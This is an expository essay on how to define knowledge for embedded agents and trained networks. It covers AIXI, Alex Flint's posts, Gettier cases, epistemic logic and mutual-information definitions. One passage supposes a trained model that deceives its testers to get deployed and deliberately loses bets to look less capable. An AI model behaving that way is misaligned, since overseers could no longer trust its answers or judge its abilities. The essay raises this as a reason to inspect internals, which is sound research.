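# Defining knowledge for embedded agents, and whether AI models can report what they know

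## What it means to ask what an embedded system knows

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, with no fixed boundary between the two. People and robots are embedded agents. Most formal theories of rational action instead describe an agent that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. Knowledge is fairly easy to define for that kind of agent. It is much harder to define for an embedded agent, because the agent's knowledge has to be a physical feature of the same world that the knowledge is about, and every description of that feature so far has counterexamples. The problem also matters in practice, because people who build AI systems want to find out what a trained system knows and have reason to doubt the answers it gives.

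### Agents outside the world and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. His mind can hold the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so her own choice is a fact about that environment. Because she is smaller than the environment, her mind can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it.

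The standard mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program $q$ that would have produced the observations and rewards so far, gives each one the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore counts about a thousand times as much. What such an agent knows is clearly defined by its weights. Rescaled to sum to one, they are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. AIXI learns by discarding the programs that the latest observation contradicts and rescaling the weights of the rest.

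This makes AIXI uncomputable, although every environment it considers is computable. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", as if the agent and its environment were made of different stuff. On their account, an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those around it. For some time, the argument that AIXI fails as a model of such an agent was mostly informal. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) aimed to state the failures precisely and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats actions and observations as one joint history.

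The simple answer fails for Emmy because she is smaller than the world she is reasoning about. A Bayesian learner, which updates its credences by the rules of probability, starts from a collection of complete hypotheses about the world, and Emmy cannot store even one. Demski and Garrabrant qualify this by noting that she might hold the correct physics and starting conditions in compact form but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. This would not be knowledge in the textbook sense either, because a Bayesian is supposed to know all the consequences of its beliefs.

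Another, more basic difficulty is that probability theory is a good guide for designing a learner from scratch, when the designer can decide where the credences go, but is much less help in finding out whether a finished machine has any credences.

### Flint's question

Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment, examines that second situation in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of six posts. Flint considers a physically closed system, such as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, and asks what would make it true, at the level of physics, that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of it.

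The container may be too easy a case, because anyone who looks inside will recognise a dog or a laptop and start from there. Flint also poses the question for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, in which one fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its own current state and those of its neighbours. Someone marks a patch of the grid and makes the same claim about it. There is no brain or circuit board to recognise, and nobody has said how the supposed knowledge is encoded or where the supposed agent ends and its environment begins. In the simplest version, there is only a list of numbers that changes over time by a fixed rule, and the claim is about some of those numbers.

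Flint sets two requirements for an answer:

- It should give necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge, such that anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge by that definition.
- It should apply to a given region of space without presupposing any structure inside or outside the region. "Agent" and "computer" may not appear as basic concepts, though the definition may build them up from something more basic.

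He wants to know what someone trying to detect or limit knowledge would be looking for. He does not ask for a practical method of doing either.

The first requirement comes from Flint's working hypothesis that nothing gains power over its environment without knowledge of it. On its own, this hypothesis helps rule out definitions that are too narrow but does little to rule out ones that are too broad. If every rock counted as accumulating knowledge, then everything with influence over the future would count too, and the hypothesis would hold trivially. To exclude the rock, Flint has to rely on judgments about particular cases. He uses such judgments to reject all four of the definitions he tries, three based on a correspondence between the region and its surroundings and one based on action. Philosophers who study knowledge work in much the same way.

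### Why not ask the machine

Flint illustrates why this matters with a robot vacuum cleaner. He would like to know whether his has acquired a sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, because if it has, and he wasn't expecting it, he might switch it off. He would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people, even if somebody could in principle work out a good deal of psychology from them. He wants to identify information in a form that is ready to guide action, and he concedes that calling this "knowledge" may stretch the ordinary word.

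A vacuum cleaner could come to know more than its makers intended because engineers now train a neural network instead of writing out rules for what the machine should do. A neural network is a large mathematical function that passes its input through layers of simple operations and contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network did on some examples. The usual training procedure is gradient descent, in which a computer works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a text, usually with more training afterwards so that it answers questions and follows instructions. While a network processes an input,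 it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one input to the next, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

The loss usually depends only on the network's outputs. If predicting where people will walk and what will annoy them lowers a vacuum cleaner's loss, gradient descent will favour parameters that make those predictions, whether or not anybody wanted a model of the household. The engineers end up with a policy, a rule that determines which action the machine takes in each situation, but they understand little about how it works internally.

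One reader suggested to Flint that an agent knows a fact if it gives the right answer when asked, or would bet on it at long odds. Flint agreed that this is a good measure where it is available, but he worries about a machine that deceives the people testing it. A policy that understood its own training could give whatever answers would persuade its overseers to deploy it, and it might accept losing bets for a while to look less capable than it is. So he wants a definition that someone could apply to the machine's internals without relying on its answers. Researchers who work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows but does not show in its ordinary outputs, start from a similar distrust of the model's answers.

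### Justified true belief and its repairs

Most modern philosophical discussion of knowledge starts from a definition with three conditions. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. The truth condition is needed because nobody can know something false, such as that eighty-four is a prime number. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who believes for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if it does. Some philosophers dispute the belief condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes Colin Radford's example of Albert, who gets most answers right in a history quiz while thinking he is guessing. Radford held that Albert knows the date of Queen Elizabeth's death without believing it.

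Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he too, without knowing it, has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because he was right by accident.

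Many philosophers tried to repair the definition, usually by adding a fourth condition or replacing justification. The most direct repair requires that S did not infer the belief from anything false. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false premise that Jones would get the job, but it fails in some cases that involve no inference. Suppose a man on a park bench sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that a dog is there. He is looking at a perfect robot dog, but his belief is true because a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away from it.

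A causal theory requires instead that the fact cause the belief. This rules out knowledge in the park bench case, since the hidden dog has no effect on what the man believes. Reliabilists require that the belief come from a process that generally produces true beliefs, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to F. P. Ramsey in 1931. The usual counterexample to both is Henry, who drives through a county full of barn facades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the one real barn and believes it is a barn. The barn causes his belief, and his eyesight is generally reliable. Yet epistemologists have traditionally judged that he doesn't know, because at almost any other spot on the road he would have been wrong. The philosopher Ernest Sosa disagrees and accepts that Henry knows there is a barn in front of him.

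Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that if P were false, S would not believe P. In an old example, a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, walks towards it and happens to find water under a rock there. He would have believed there was water even if there had been none, so his belief is not sensitive, and the condition correctly denies him knowledge. But Saul Kripke described a version of Henry's county in which all the facades are green and all the real barns are red. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is then sensitive, but his belief that he sees a barn is not. It would be odd if he knew that he saw a red barn but not that he saw a barn. Most epistemologists now reject the condition.

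Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that patches of this kind could not work. If an extra condition does not itself guarantee truth, a justified belief can meet it and still be false. Changing the story so that the belief is true by luck produces a new Gettier case. A causal theory avoids this argument because a fact has to obtain before it can cause anything, but the barn case still counts against it.

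### Whether the definition needs a believer

Flint read this literature, mostly through the Stanford entry, and found it disappointing. He thinks philosophers spend too much effort on the word "know". His more serious complaint is that they start with a subject who has beliefs and then ask which of those beliefs are knowledge. He wants to start with the physics, where both the subject and the beliefs still need explaining.

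He has a point about the definitions above. Each repair keeps the line "S believes P". Gettier also quotes rival definitions from Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, which use "accepts" and "is sure that", but these are still attitudes of a person. The clearest evidence comes from Alvin Goldman, who worked on both causal and reliabilist theories. In 1979 he asked for a theory of justified belief that used no epistemic terms. He excluded "knows that", "sees that" and "has good grounds", but allowed "believes that". His theory therefore gives no way to tell which cells in a Game of Life grid, if any, have beliefs.

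The complaint is much less fair to Fred Dretske. In *Knowledge and the flow of information* (1983), he characterised knowledge as belief produced by information, which he thought exists whether or not anyone is there to receive it. In his summary, a signal's content is the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. *Epistemology & Information* gives the standard illustration, in which twenty rings in a tree stump carry the information that the tree is twenty years old. This is already a relation between physical things. Dretske also wanted a definition under which a frog, a rat or his dog could know something, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports, and he asked what an animal with a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs would gain from also having a justification. D. M. Armstrong's account is similar. According to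 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reliabilism, it counts a belief that does not rest on inference as knowledge if the belief has properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature.

Dretske's definition of knowledge still refers to a subject. As Jaeger (2004) gives it, S knows that a thing is F if and only if S believes that it is F and the information that it is F causes or sustains the belief. The subject also affects what information a signal carries, because that depends on the probability that the thing is F given the signal and what the subject already knows.

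Dretske did try to describe some of what happens inside the believer. He held that perception brings in information in a raw, analog form, which conceptual centres then process selectively, and that seeing a duck differs from recognising it as a duck in how the information is coded. This is similar to Flint's distinction between a vacuum cleaner that has stored videos of people and one that has worked out how they think. The causal and reliabilist theories explain in physical terms how a belief is linked to the fact it is about, but they mostly take the belief itself for granted. This does little harm when the knower is a dog, since it is clear which part of the scene is the dog, but in a trained network, finding the belief is a large part of the problem.

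## Knowledge as what a state rules out

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, defines knowledge without mentioning belief, so it avoids the problem of finding the belief. In this definition, a person's information rules out some ways the world might be and leaves others open, and the person knows whatever is true in all the ways left open. Someone in San Francisco on a sunny day, with no news from London, knows that it is sunny in San Francisco. They don't know whether it is sunny in London, because in some of the remaining possibilities it is raining there. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book-length treatment of the subject, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962.

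In the 1980s, computer scientists began to apply the idea to machines. Engineers who design protocols, the rules by which computers on a network exchange messages, often explain them in terms of knowledge. They say, for example, that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, complained that formal proofs about protocols left out this reasoning and were therefore hard to follow. They needed an exact definition of knowledge to include it in the proofs.

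### Four positions and one sensor

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) divides a system into components and an environment, which is everything else that matters to the analysis. At any moment, each component is in a local state, which holds all the information the component has access to. A global state consists of the environment's state and the local state of every component. A component knows a proposition in a given global state if the proposition is true in every possible global state where that component's local state is the same. The components may be people or robots, but the book also treats wires and message buffers as knowers.

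Suppose an object sits in one of four positions in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. A sensor records L if the object is in the left half and R if it is in the right half. The four possible global states are (1, L), (2, L), (3, R) and (4, R). When the object is at position 1, the sensor's local state is L, and the possible states with that reading are (1, L) and (2, L). The sensor therefore knows whatever is true in both.

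| Proposition | Positions where it is true | Positions where the sensor knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The object is in the left half | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| The object is not at position 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| The object is at position 1 | 1 | none |
| The object is at an odd-numbered position | 1, 3 | none |
| The object is at one of the four positions | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

When the object is at position 3, it is not at position 4, but the sensor doesn't know this because it can also read R when the object is at 4.

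The same definition covers knowledge about knowledge. In one of the book's examples, a sender keeps transmitting a single bit over a faulty line until it receives an acknowledgement. After the receiver gets the bit, it knows the bit's value and sends acknowledgements forever. When one arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the value. But the receiver never finds out whether an acknowledgement got through, because if the sender's messages stop arriving, the line may have lost them.

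The main properties of this kind of knowledge are easy to derive from the sensor. Its reading divides the four states into two cells, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Write a proposition as the set $E$ of states in which it is true, and write $P(s)$ for the cell that contains state $s$. Then the sensor knows $E$ in exactly these states:

$$K(E) = \{\, s : P(s) \subseteq E \,\}$$

Knowledge is factive, meaning that a component can know only truths. Every state belongs to its own cell, so if $E$ contains the whole cell, it contains the actual state. Knowledge is also closed under logical consequence, because if $E$ and "if $E$ then $F$" are both true throughout the cell, so is $F$.

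Positive introspection means that if the sensor knows something, it knows that it knows it. Negative introspection means that if the sensor doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't know it. Both hold because $K(E)$ always consists of whole cells. If the actual state is in $K(E)$, its whole cell is too, so the sensor knows $K(E)$. The states outside $K(E)$ also form whole cells, so when the sensor doesn't know $E$, it knows that it doesn't. Logicians call the resulting system S5. It also includes the rule that a component knows everything that is true in all possible states.

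Despite their name, the introspection properties are only two formulas, and a machine can satisfy both without being able to report anything about itself. When the object is at position 1, the sensor knows that it doesn't know whether the object is there, although no part of the sensor monitors its own reading. The definition requires only that whenever the reading is L, the sensor doesn't know whether the object is at position 1, and an analyst can work that out from the full list of states.

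### Machines without stored sentences

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, used this approach to argue against the usual view of machine knowledge at the time. On that view, a machine knew a fact if its state encoded the fact as a sentence in some formal language, or if the sentence followed from other encoded sentences by the rules of a logic. Rosenschein instead proposed the situated-automata approach, which looks at how the machine's state is related to the state of its environment over time. The person analyzing the machine still uses logic as a language, but the machine need not contain any.

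Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, pointed out that a machine can satisfy S5 on this definition without storing formulas as data structures, and they built machines this way. According to an online overview titled *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the designer first specifies an agent in essentially a logic of knowledge. A compiler then turns the specification into a digital machine that manipulates no symbols and provably responds within a fixed time. The designer can say what the finished machine knows, even though the machine contains no sentences.

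This definition provides much of what Flint asked for. It applies to any component with states, such as a patch of cells in the Game of Life, whereas Goldman's theory of justified belief needed a subject who believes things. It also gives the traditional verdict that Henry, in the county of barn facades, does not know that he sees a barn, because his local state would have been the same if he had been looking at a facade.

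The definition is this strict about every error the analyst regards as possible. Suppose the sensor sometimes sticks, so that (3, L) must be listed as a possible state. Then the sensor no longer knows that the object is in the left half when it reads L, even if it sticks only once in a million readings. But the mutual information between the reading and the object's position, which is the number of bits by which learning the reading reduces uncertainty about the position, would hardly change. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge in passing that their San Francisco example assumes the person doesn't consider it possible that he is hallucinating and it is in fact raining heavily.

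### What the analyst has to supply

What a component knows under this definition depends heavily on which states are listed as possible. If the list contains only the actual state, every component knows every truth, including a component whose state never changes. If it contains every combination of a local state with an arrangement of the outside world, no component knows anything about the outside except what is true in all of those arrangements. The definition is useful only for lists between these extremes, where the way the system works rules out some combinations. Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of list to the designer or analyst, which is reasonable for a protocol because that person presumably has a model of what can happen. It is less clear where the list would come from for a trained network whose designers don't understand how it works.

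Even small changes to the list can matter. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) describe two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe their surroundings, never forget anything and send each other only honest messages. Suppose Alice can't tell whether it is raining in San Francisco, but she knows that if it is raining, Bob knows that it is, and that if it isn't, Bob doesn't know that it isn't. This is consistent with S5.

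But suppose $p$ were false. Bob could then tell Alice that he doesn't know $p$, and she would conclude that it isn't raining. They would have discovered a fact about the weather just by talking, when neither knew anything about it beforehand, which is impossible. So $p$ must be true whenever Alice is in this condition. This means that she knows $p$, which contradicts our assumption that she doesn't.

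Now let $p$ be the proposition that the line between Alice and Bob is working. Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it, so he knows that the line works. Alice doesn't know this, but she knows that if the line works, Bob knows it, and that if it is down, Bob can't tell, because for all he knows she didn't write. This is the condition that was impossible before. The earlier argument relied on the assumption that the truth of $p$ has no effect on which messages get through, which is false here.

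The analyst also has to choose a boundary around the component. Fagin and colleagues note that one can treat a message buffer in a network as a component or as part of the environment. In the sensor example, if we draw the boundary around the sensor and the object together, the component always knows the object's exact position. If we draw it around the sensor's casing, which is the same in all four states, the component knows only that the object is in one of the four positions. Scott Garrabrant's definition, which looks at the policies available to an agent, also starts from a chosen division between agent and environment. For Flint's question, the boundary is a smaller problem than the list of states, because in his set-up someone has already marked out the region.

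### The machine that knows the factors

The best-known objection to the definition is that it makes every component logically omniscient, meaning that the component knows all logical truths and all the logical consequences of anything it knows. Suppose a machine stores the number 8051 and does nothing with it. In every possible state where the machine's local state is the same, the stored number is 8051, and 8051 equals 83 × 97 because arithmetic does not vary between states. So by the definition, the machine knows the factors of its number. It would also know the factors of a number hundreds of digits long, even if finding them took an impractical amount of computing.

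Changing which states count as possible for a component does not fix this. It can remove factivity or the introspection properties, but Fagin and colleagues show that closure under consequence and knowledge of all logical truths remain after any such change. They illustrate the difficulty with a logic puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. A child who is not very bright may have enough information to work out that his own forehead is muddy but fail to do so. He knows it by the definition, but he can't act on it.

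They don't think this makes the definition useless. They treat knowledge as something an outsider ascribes to a system's components, without assuming that the components compute it or could answer questions about it. The definition is still good for proving ignorance, because if the receiver of a message doesn't know a fact in this sense, no program running on the receiver's local state can establish that fact with certainty.

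Defining knowledge as what a state rules out is poorly suited to finding the kind of knowledge that worried Flint. If a vacuum cleaner's videos of people rule out every possible state in which human psychology is different, then by this definition the vacuum cleaner knows human psychology as soon as it finishes recording.

### Knowing what one can compute

Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, reply to the objection by including the machine's own procedure in the definition. They split a component's local state into an algorithm $A$ and the remaining data $\ell$. The algorithm takes a sentence $\varphi$ and the data, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "Yes" means that the component knows $\varphi$. "No" means that it doesn't, which is different from saying that $\varphi$ is false, and "?" means that the algorithm can't tell. The component has algorithmic knowledge of $\varphi$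 exactly when

$$A(\varphi, \ell) = \text{"Yes"}$$

The algorithm has to be part of the local state because the existence of a suitable algorithm is not enough. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" gives the right answer. A machine able to run both would still not know which to use.

Under the new definition, two machines that store 8051 can differ in what they know about it. One has a routine that divides the number by each prime in turn. When asked whether the number is composite, it finds that 83 is a divisor and returns "Yes". The other has no such routine and returns "?". Halpern and colleagues apply the same idea to encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, so under the old definition an eavesdropper who intercepts it knows the original message. Under the new definition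 only the recipient does, because only the recipient has the secret key needed to decrypt it efficiently.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares this reply with three others. One lets an agent treat logically inconsistent worlds as possible, so a machine that hadn't factored 8051 could treat a world in which 8051 is prime as possible. But the analyst would still have to decide which impossible worlds to include, and it's hard to see how to do that without already knowing what the machine has worked out.

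The algorithmic reply gives up most of the logic. Halpern and colleagues accept that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties unless the algorithm is restricted. It isn't even factive, since a program that always returns "Yes" would "know" every falsehood, so they describe the unrestricted notion as a kind of belief. To recover knowledge, they require the algorithm to be sound, meaning that it returns "Yes" only when the component knows the proposition in the old sense, and "No" only when it doesn't. But the old sense requires a list of possible states, which the analyst still has to supply. If the algorithm is also complete, so that it never returns "?", the two kinds of knowledge coincide and logical omniscience returns.

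The analyst must also choose the length of a round, the model's basic unit of time, because the algorithm must finish within one round. The factoring routine needs 23 divisions to reach 83. If a round allows only 20, the machine doesn't yet know that 8051 is composite, and the analyst has to spread the computation over several rounds. The line between algorithm and data is also partly a matter of convenience. A secret key can count as data or as part of the decryption procedure. The recipient can read the same messages either way, but the choice affects whether we say the eavesdropper lacks a fact or a skill.

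For a physical machine, the most serious drawback is that the algorithm takes sentences as input. Its answer can depend on wording, so it may return "Yes" to one sentence and "?" to a logically equivalent one. The situated-automata approach worked for machines with no sentences in them. A robot vacuum cleaner has no procedure that accepts a claim about human psychology and returns a verdict, so somebody would have to decide which of its physical processes counts as one. A language model accepts sentences and can answer "Yes" or "No", but if we use those answers to test what it knows, we are relying on the machine's own reports, which Flint wanted to avoid.

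## Knowledge as correlation with the world

A thermometer's reading rises and falls with the temperature, even though the thermometer doesn't use sentences. Correlations like this exist between all sorts of physical objects, so they are a natural starting point for a definition of knowledge that applies to any of them. Flint's three definitions based on correspondence all build on such correlations. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) calls the physical region that might hold knowledge the map and its surroundings the territory.

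### Maps that look like the territory

Under Flint's simplest definition, a region accumulates knowledge if it resembles the whole system more closely over time. For example, if we found drawings of the nearby coastline on an old sailing ship, we would say the ship contained knowledge, and we could watch the drawings improve during the voyage.

Flint suggests a way to quantify the resemblance. For example, we can convert a street map and a picture of the same ground to greyscale, then compare their brightness at each matching point. If the brightness on the map helps to predict the brightness in the picture, the two correspond. The same method works for figurines on a military planning table, because we can plot their positions against the positions of real cities or people.

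The method fails when the map is a file on a computer. The file depends on the coastline, but the memory cells that hold it are not laid out like the coastline, and if the file is compressed, one cell may depend on large parts of the drawing. Comparing the cells with the coast point by point would probably reveal nothing. The method can also find a false match, since a stain on a tablecloth can happen to have the outline of an island. Both mistakes come from looking at only one configuration of the system. To tell whether the file corresponds to the coastline under some unknown code, we need to know how the file would have differed if the coastline had been different.

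### Counting bits over many runs

Flint's next definition takes this into account. Knowledge is accumulating in a region if the mutual information between the region and the rest of the system is increasing. In his example, a computer inside the shipping container scans it with a camera, finds a certain object and records the object's location in memory.

Suppose the object is in one of eight places, numbered 0 to 7 and equally likely. Call its place $Y$. The entropy of $Y$ measures our uncertainty about it in bits:

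$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

This comes to 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to single out one of eight equally likely places. The computer writes the place in binary in a register, a group of three memory cells. If $R$ is the content of the register, the mutual information is

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

where $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty left once we know $R$. Before the scan, the register reads 000 wherever the object is, so the uncertainty is still 3 bits and the mutual information is 0. After the scan no uncertainty is left, and the mutual information is 3 bits. It would be the same under any other code that gave each place its own pattern, so this definition has no difficulty with the computer file.

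One run is not enough to calculate any of this. If the object is in place 5 and the register reads 101, the register may have recorded the place, or it may be stuck at 101. Flint would set up the container repeatedly with the object in different places, and count how often each configuration of the computer occurs with each configuration of its surroundings. He could do this without knowing that the thing is a computer, though he would need a great many runs.

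The analyst also has to decide how often the object goes in each place. If it goes in place 0 half the time and the other seven places share the rest equally, $H(Y)$ falls to about 2.4 bits. The register's score falls too, although the register works as before. If the object always goes in place 5, the score is zero. This is a problem for facts that never vary. The laws of physics are the same in every run, so no region has any mutual information with them unless the analyst adds imaginary runs with different laws. The same is true of whatever is constant in human psychology, which Flint worries his vacuum cleaner might learn. The definition therefore needs the analyst's list of possible states, which caused trouble for epistemic logic, and a probability for each state.

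Chloe Thompson proposed a measure that needs only one run in a comment on Flint's post. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so given $r$ as input. She suggested that $r$ contains $K(x) - K(x \mid r)$ bits of knowledge about $x$. We could then score an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how it got its inscription. A dot that someone drew at random on a map would also count as knowledge if it happened to be in the right place, and she thought this was a good thing.

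Thompson soon decided that her measure didn't do what she wanted. A short program can take an impractically long time to run, so program length doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. She also found that the average of her measure over many cases is close to ordinary mutual information. Her measure would also be little help with our eight places, because Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and this constant can easily be more than 3 bits.

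### The computer's case

The light that enters the camera also falls on the case that houses the computer. Each photon that strikes the case may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and the pattern of these tiny changes depends on where the object is. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the pattern $C$ fully determines the object's place. Then $H(Y \mid C) = 0$, and the case has 3 bits of mutual information with the object's place, as many as the register. The same is true of any other object on which the light leaves such an imprint. Similarly, a rock in orbit picks up a great deal of information about human affairs from light reflected off the Earth. Flint doesn't think the rock or the case knows these things, so he rejects the definition.

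One reader objected that a real imprint would be noisy, and that unknown noise can destroy mutual information altogether. For example, suppose the computer encrypts a copy of the register by picking three random bits as a key and flipping each bit of the copy where the key has a 1. Place 5 is 101 in binary, so with the key 011 the encrypted copy reads 110. Someone who has only the copy can't exclude any of the eight places, because each place goes with exactly one of the eight equally likely keys. The copy therefore has 0 bits of mutual information with the place. The key also has 0 bits, but the copy and the key together have 3. If the noise in the container acted on the imprint like an unknown key, the mutual information in that case would be zero too.

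Ordinary noise is unlikely to be so thorough. Suppose each small patch of the case responds to whether the object is in places 0 to 3 or 4 to 7, but so weakly that it indicates the correct half only 51% of the time. A single patch carries about 0.0003 bits. But if the patches' errors are independent, a majority vote over 100,000 of them would be wrong less than once in a billion runs. A real imprint might well carry less than 3 bits, but probably enough for the counterexample to work.

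The definition also goes wrong when a system learns about itself. Flint imagines a computer that uses an electron microscope to build up a circuit diagram of its own processor, which ought to count as gaining knowledge. But nobody who knows the configuration $Z$ of the computer has any uncertainty left about $Z$, so

$$I(Z;Z) = H(Z)$$

The computer's information about itself always equals its entropy, whether or not it ever switches on the microscope. The same is true of a rock, which makes the rock a perfect map of itself.

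Another reader asked whether some part of the computer would still be gaining knowledge about the whole. The memory that holds the diagram does gain information about the processor, as long as the runs include computers with different circuits. But this requires drawing a boundary between the memory and the processor, and Flint wanted a definition that didn't depend on knowing the parts.

### Abstraction layers and the video recorder

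The imprint on the case is useless to the computer because no program running on the computer can read it. Flint tries to express this in physical terms in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*. A digital abstraction layer is a way of sorting a system's detailed, low-level configurations into groups, called high-level configurations, so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. If $T$ is the rule that takes each low-level configuration $s$ to the next, and $f(s)$ is the group that $s$ belongs to, there must be some rule $G$ such that

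$$f(T(s)) = G(f(s))$$

The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a huge number of ways, but the computer treats each arrangement as either high or low. If we know which cells are high, we can predict the next step of the program without knowing where each electron is. DNA has a similar abstraction layer, in which countless arrangements of atoms count as one of four bases, so each position holds 2 bits. In one pattern built in the Game of Life, blocks of many thousands of cells behave like single cells of a larger Game of Life. Grouping arrangements of the small cells by the states of the large cells gives an abstraction layer. Grouping them by whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells does not, because knowing whether the current counts are odd or even doesn't tell us whether the next ones will be.

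Flint then defines knowledge as mutual information between the high-level configuration of such a layer within the region and the low-level configuration of the whole system. Under this definition, the register still scores 3 bits, but the case no longer gets a score because photon damage to a case forms no such layer.

As worded, though, the definition counts random bits as knowledge. The register is part of the whole system, so the system's low-level configuration determines what the register reads. As one reader pointed out, the mutual information is therefore just the entropy of the high-level configuration. A register that filled itself with three random bits would score 3, the same as one that had recorded the object's place. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this, and that abstraction layers do not solve the problem of self-knowledge as he had thought. We can stop the random bits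 from counting by comparing the register only with things outside it, but then the definition no longer covers self-knowledge. We also have to let the prediction rule take account of inputs, because the current contents of the memory don't determine what the camera will see next.

Flint's own counterexample is a computer that does nothing but record every image from its camera. It stores the images in the same sort of memory cells that another computer would use for a model of its surroundings, so both have the right kind of layer, and the recorder scores at least as high as the computer with the model. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. For any function $t$ that we apply to some data $X$,

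$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Computation without new observations can preserve information about the world or lose it, but can't add any.

This result is odd. Suppose the eight places form a ring. At the start of each run, someone picks a random starting place and a random step from 0 to 7, and every hour the object moves along the ring by that step. After a day, a recorder has 24 readings, which carry 6 bits about the object's movements, 3 for the starting place and 3 for the step. A machine that works out both and deletes the readings also has 6 bits. But a machine that works out the step and keeps only that has 3, although it has learned how the object moves and could predict every later position from one more reading. Similarly, a person who understands what she has seen but can't recall most of it would score lower than a video camera.

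Flint grants that the recorder accumulates some knowledge. But he rejects the implication that replacing its data with a model never counts as a gain, since a model was what worried him most in the vacuum cleaner. He opens his next post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, by noting that mutual information does not distinguish raw sensor data from useful models, and then turns to what a system does with its information.

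### Choosing the level of description

The commenter duck_master replied that Flint had given up too early. They argued that mutual information is basically the right definition for knowledge of the world, and that the rock, the case and the recorder really do have knowledge. But how much an object knows, in their view, depends on the level at which we describe it. The orbiting rock contains information about human affairs when we describe it atom by atom, but when we describe only its visible features, the only information left is some about its chemical make-up and largest fractures.

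This deals fairly well with the computer's case, which scores 3 bits at the level of electrons and 0 at the level of anything we can see. One reader also gave some reason to prefer the coarser description, noting that a ship's chart moved a few atoms to the left would still be the same chart, whereas the imprint on a rock might not survive such a change. But the analyst has to choose the level, and no choice of level helps with the recorder, which stores its data in the same kind of memory as the machine with the model.

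Flint accepted that the rock contains the information but replied that he needs to know what an AI can act on. duck_master then added the condition that the representation must be simple enough for an agent to use, and gave the example of a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so the computer could not act on its own records.

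### How hard the information is to extract

Other commenters tried to build this kind of difficulty into the definition. One proposed measuring the knowledge a region contains about a thing by how many yes-or-no questions about the thing an observer could answer after examining the region. The observer would have no prior exposure to the thing and could spend only limited effort. An ordinary rock would then contain little knowledge, because getting anything out of it takes so much work. Another commenter suggested that the definition left out computational work, and that knowledge is often the stored result of work already done.

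Flint thought the limit on effort was "really spot on". He compared four sources of knowledge about chemistry:

1. a textbook
2. the journal papers from which someone could in principle work out everything in the textbook
3. the raw experimental data from which someone could work out the papers
4. the apparatus and materials that could produce the data

The apparatus can answer the most questions but takes the most effort to use, while the textbook can answer the fewest and takes the least effort. Mutual information reflects only the number of questions each can answer, so it ranks the textbook last.

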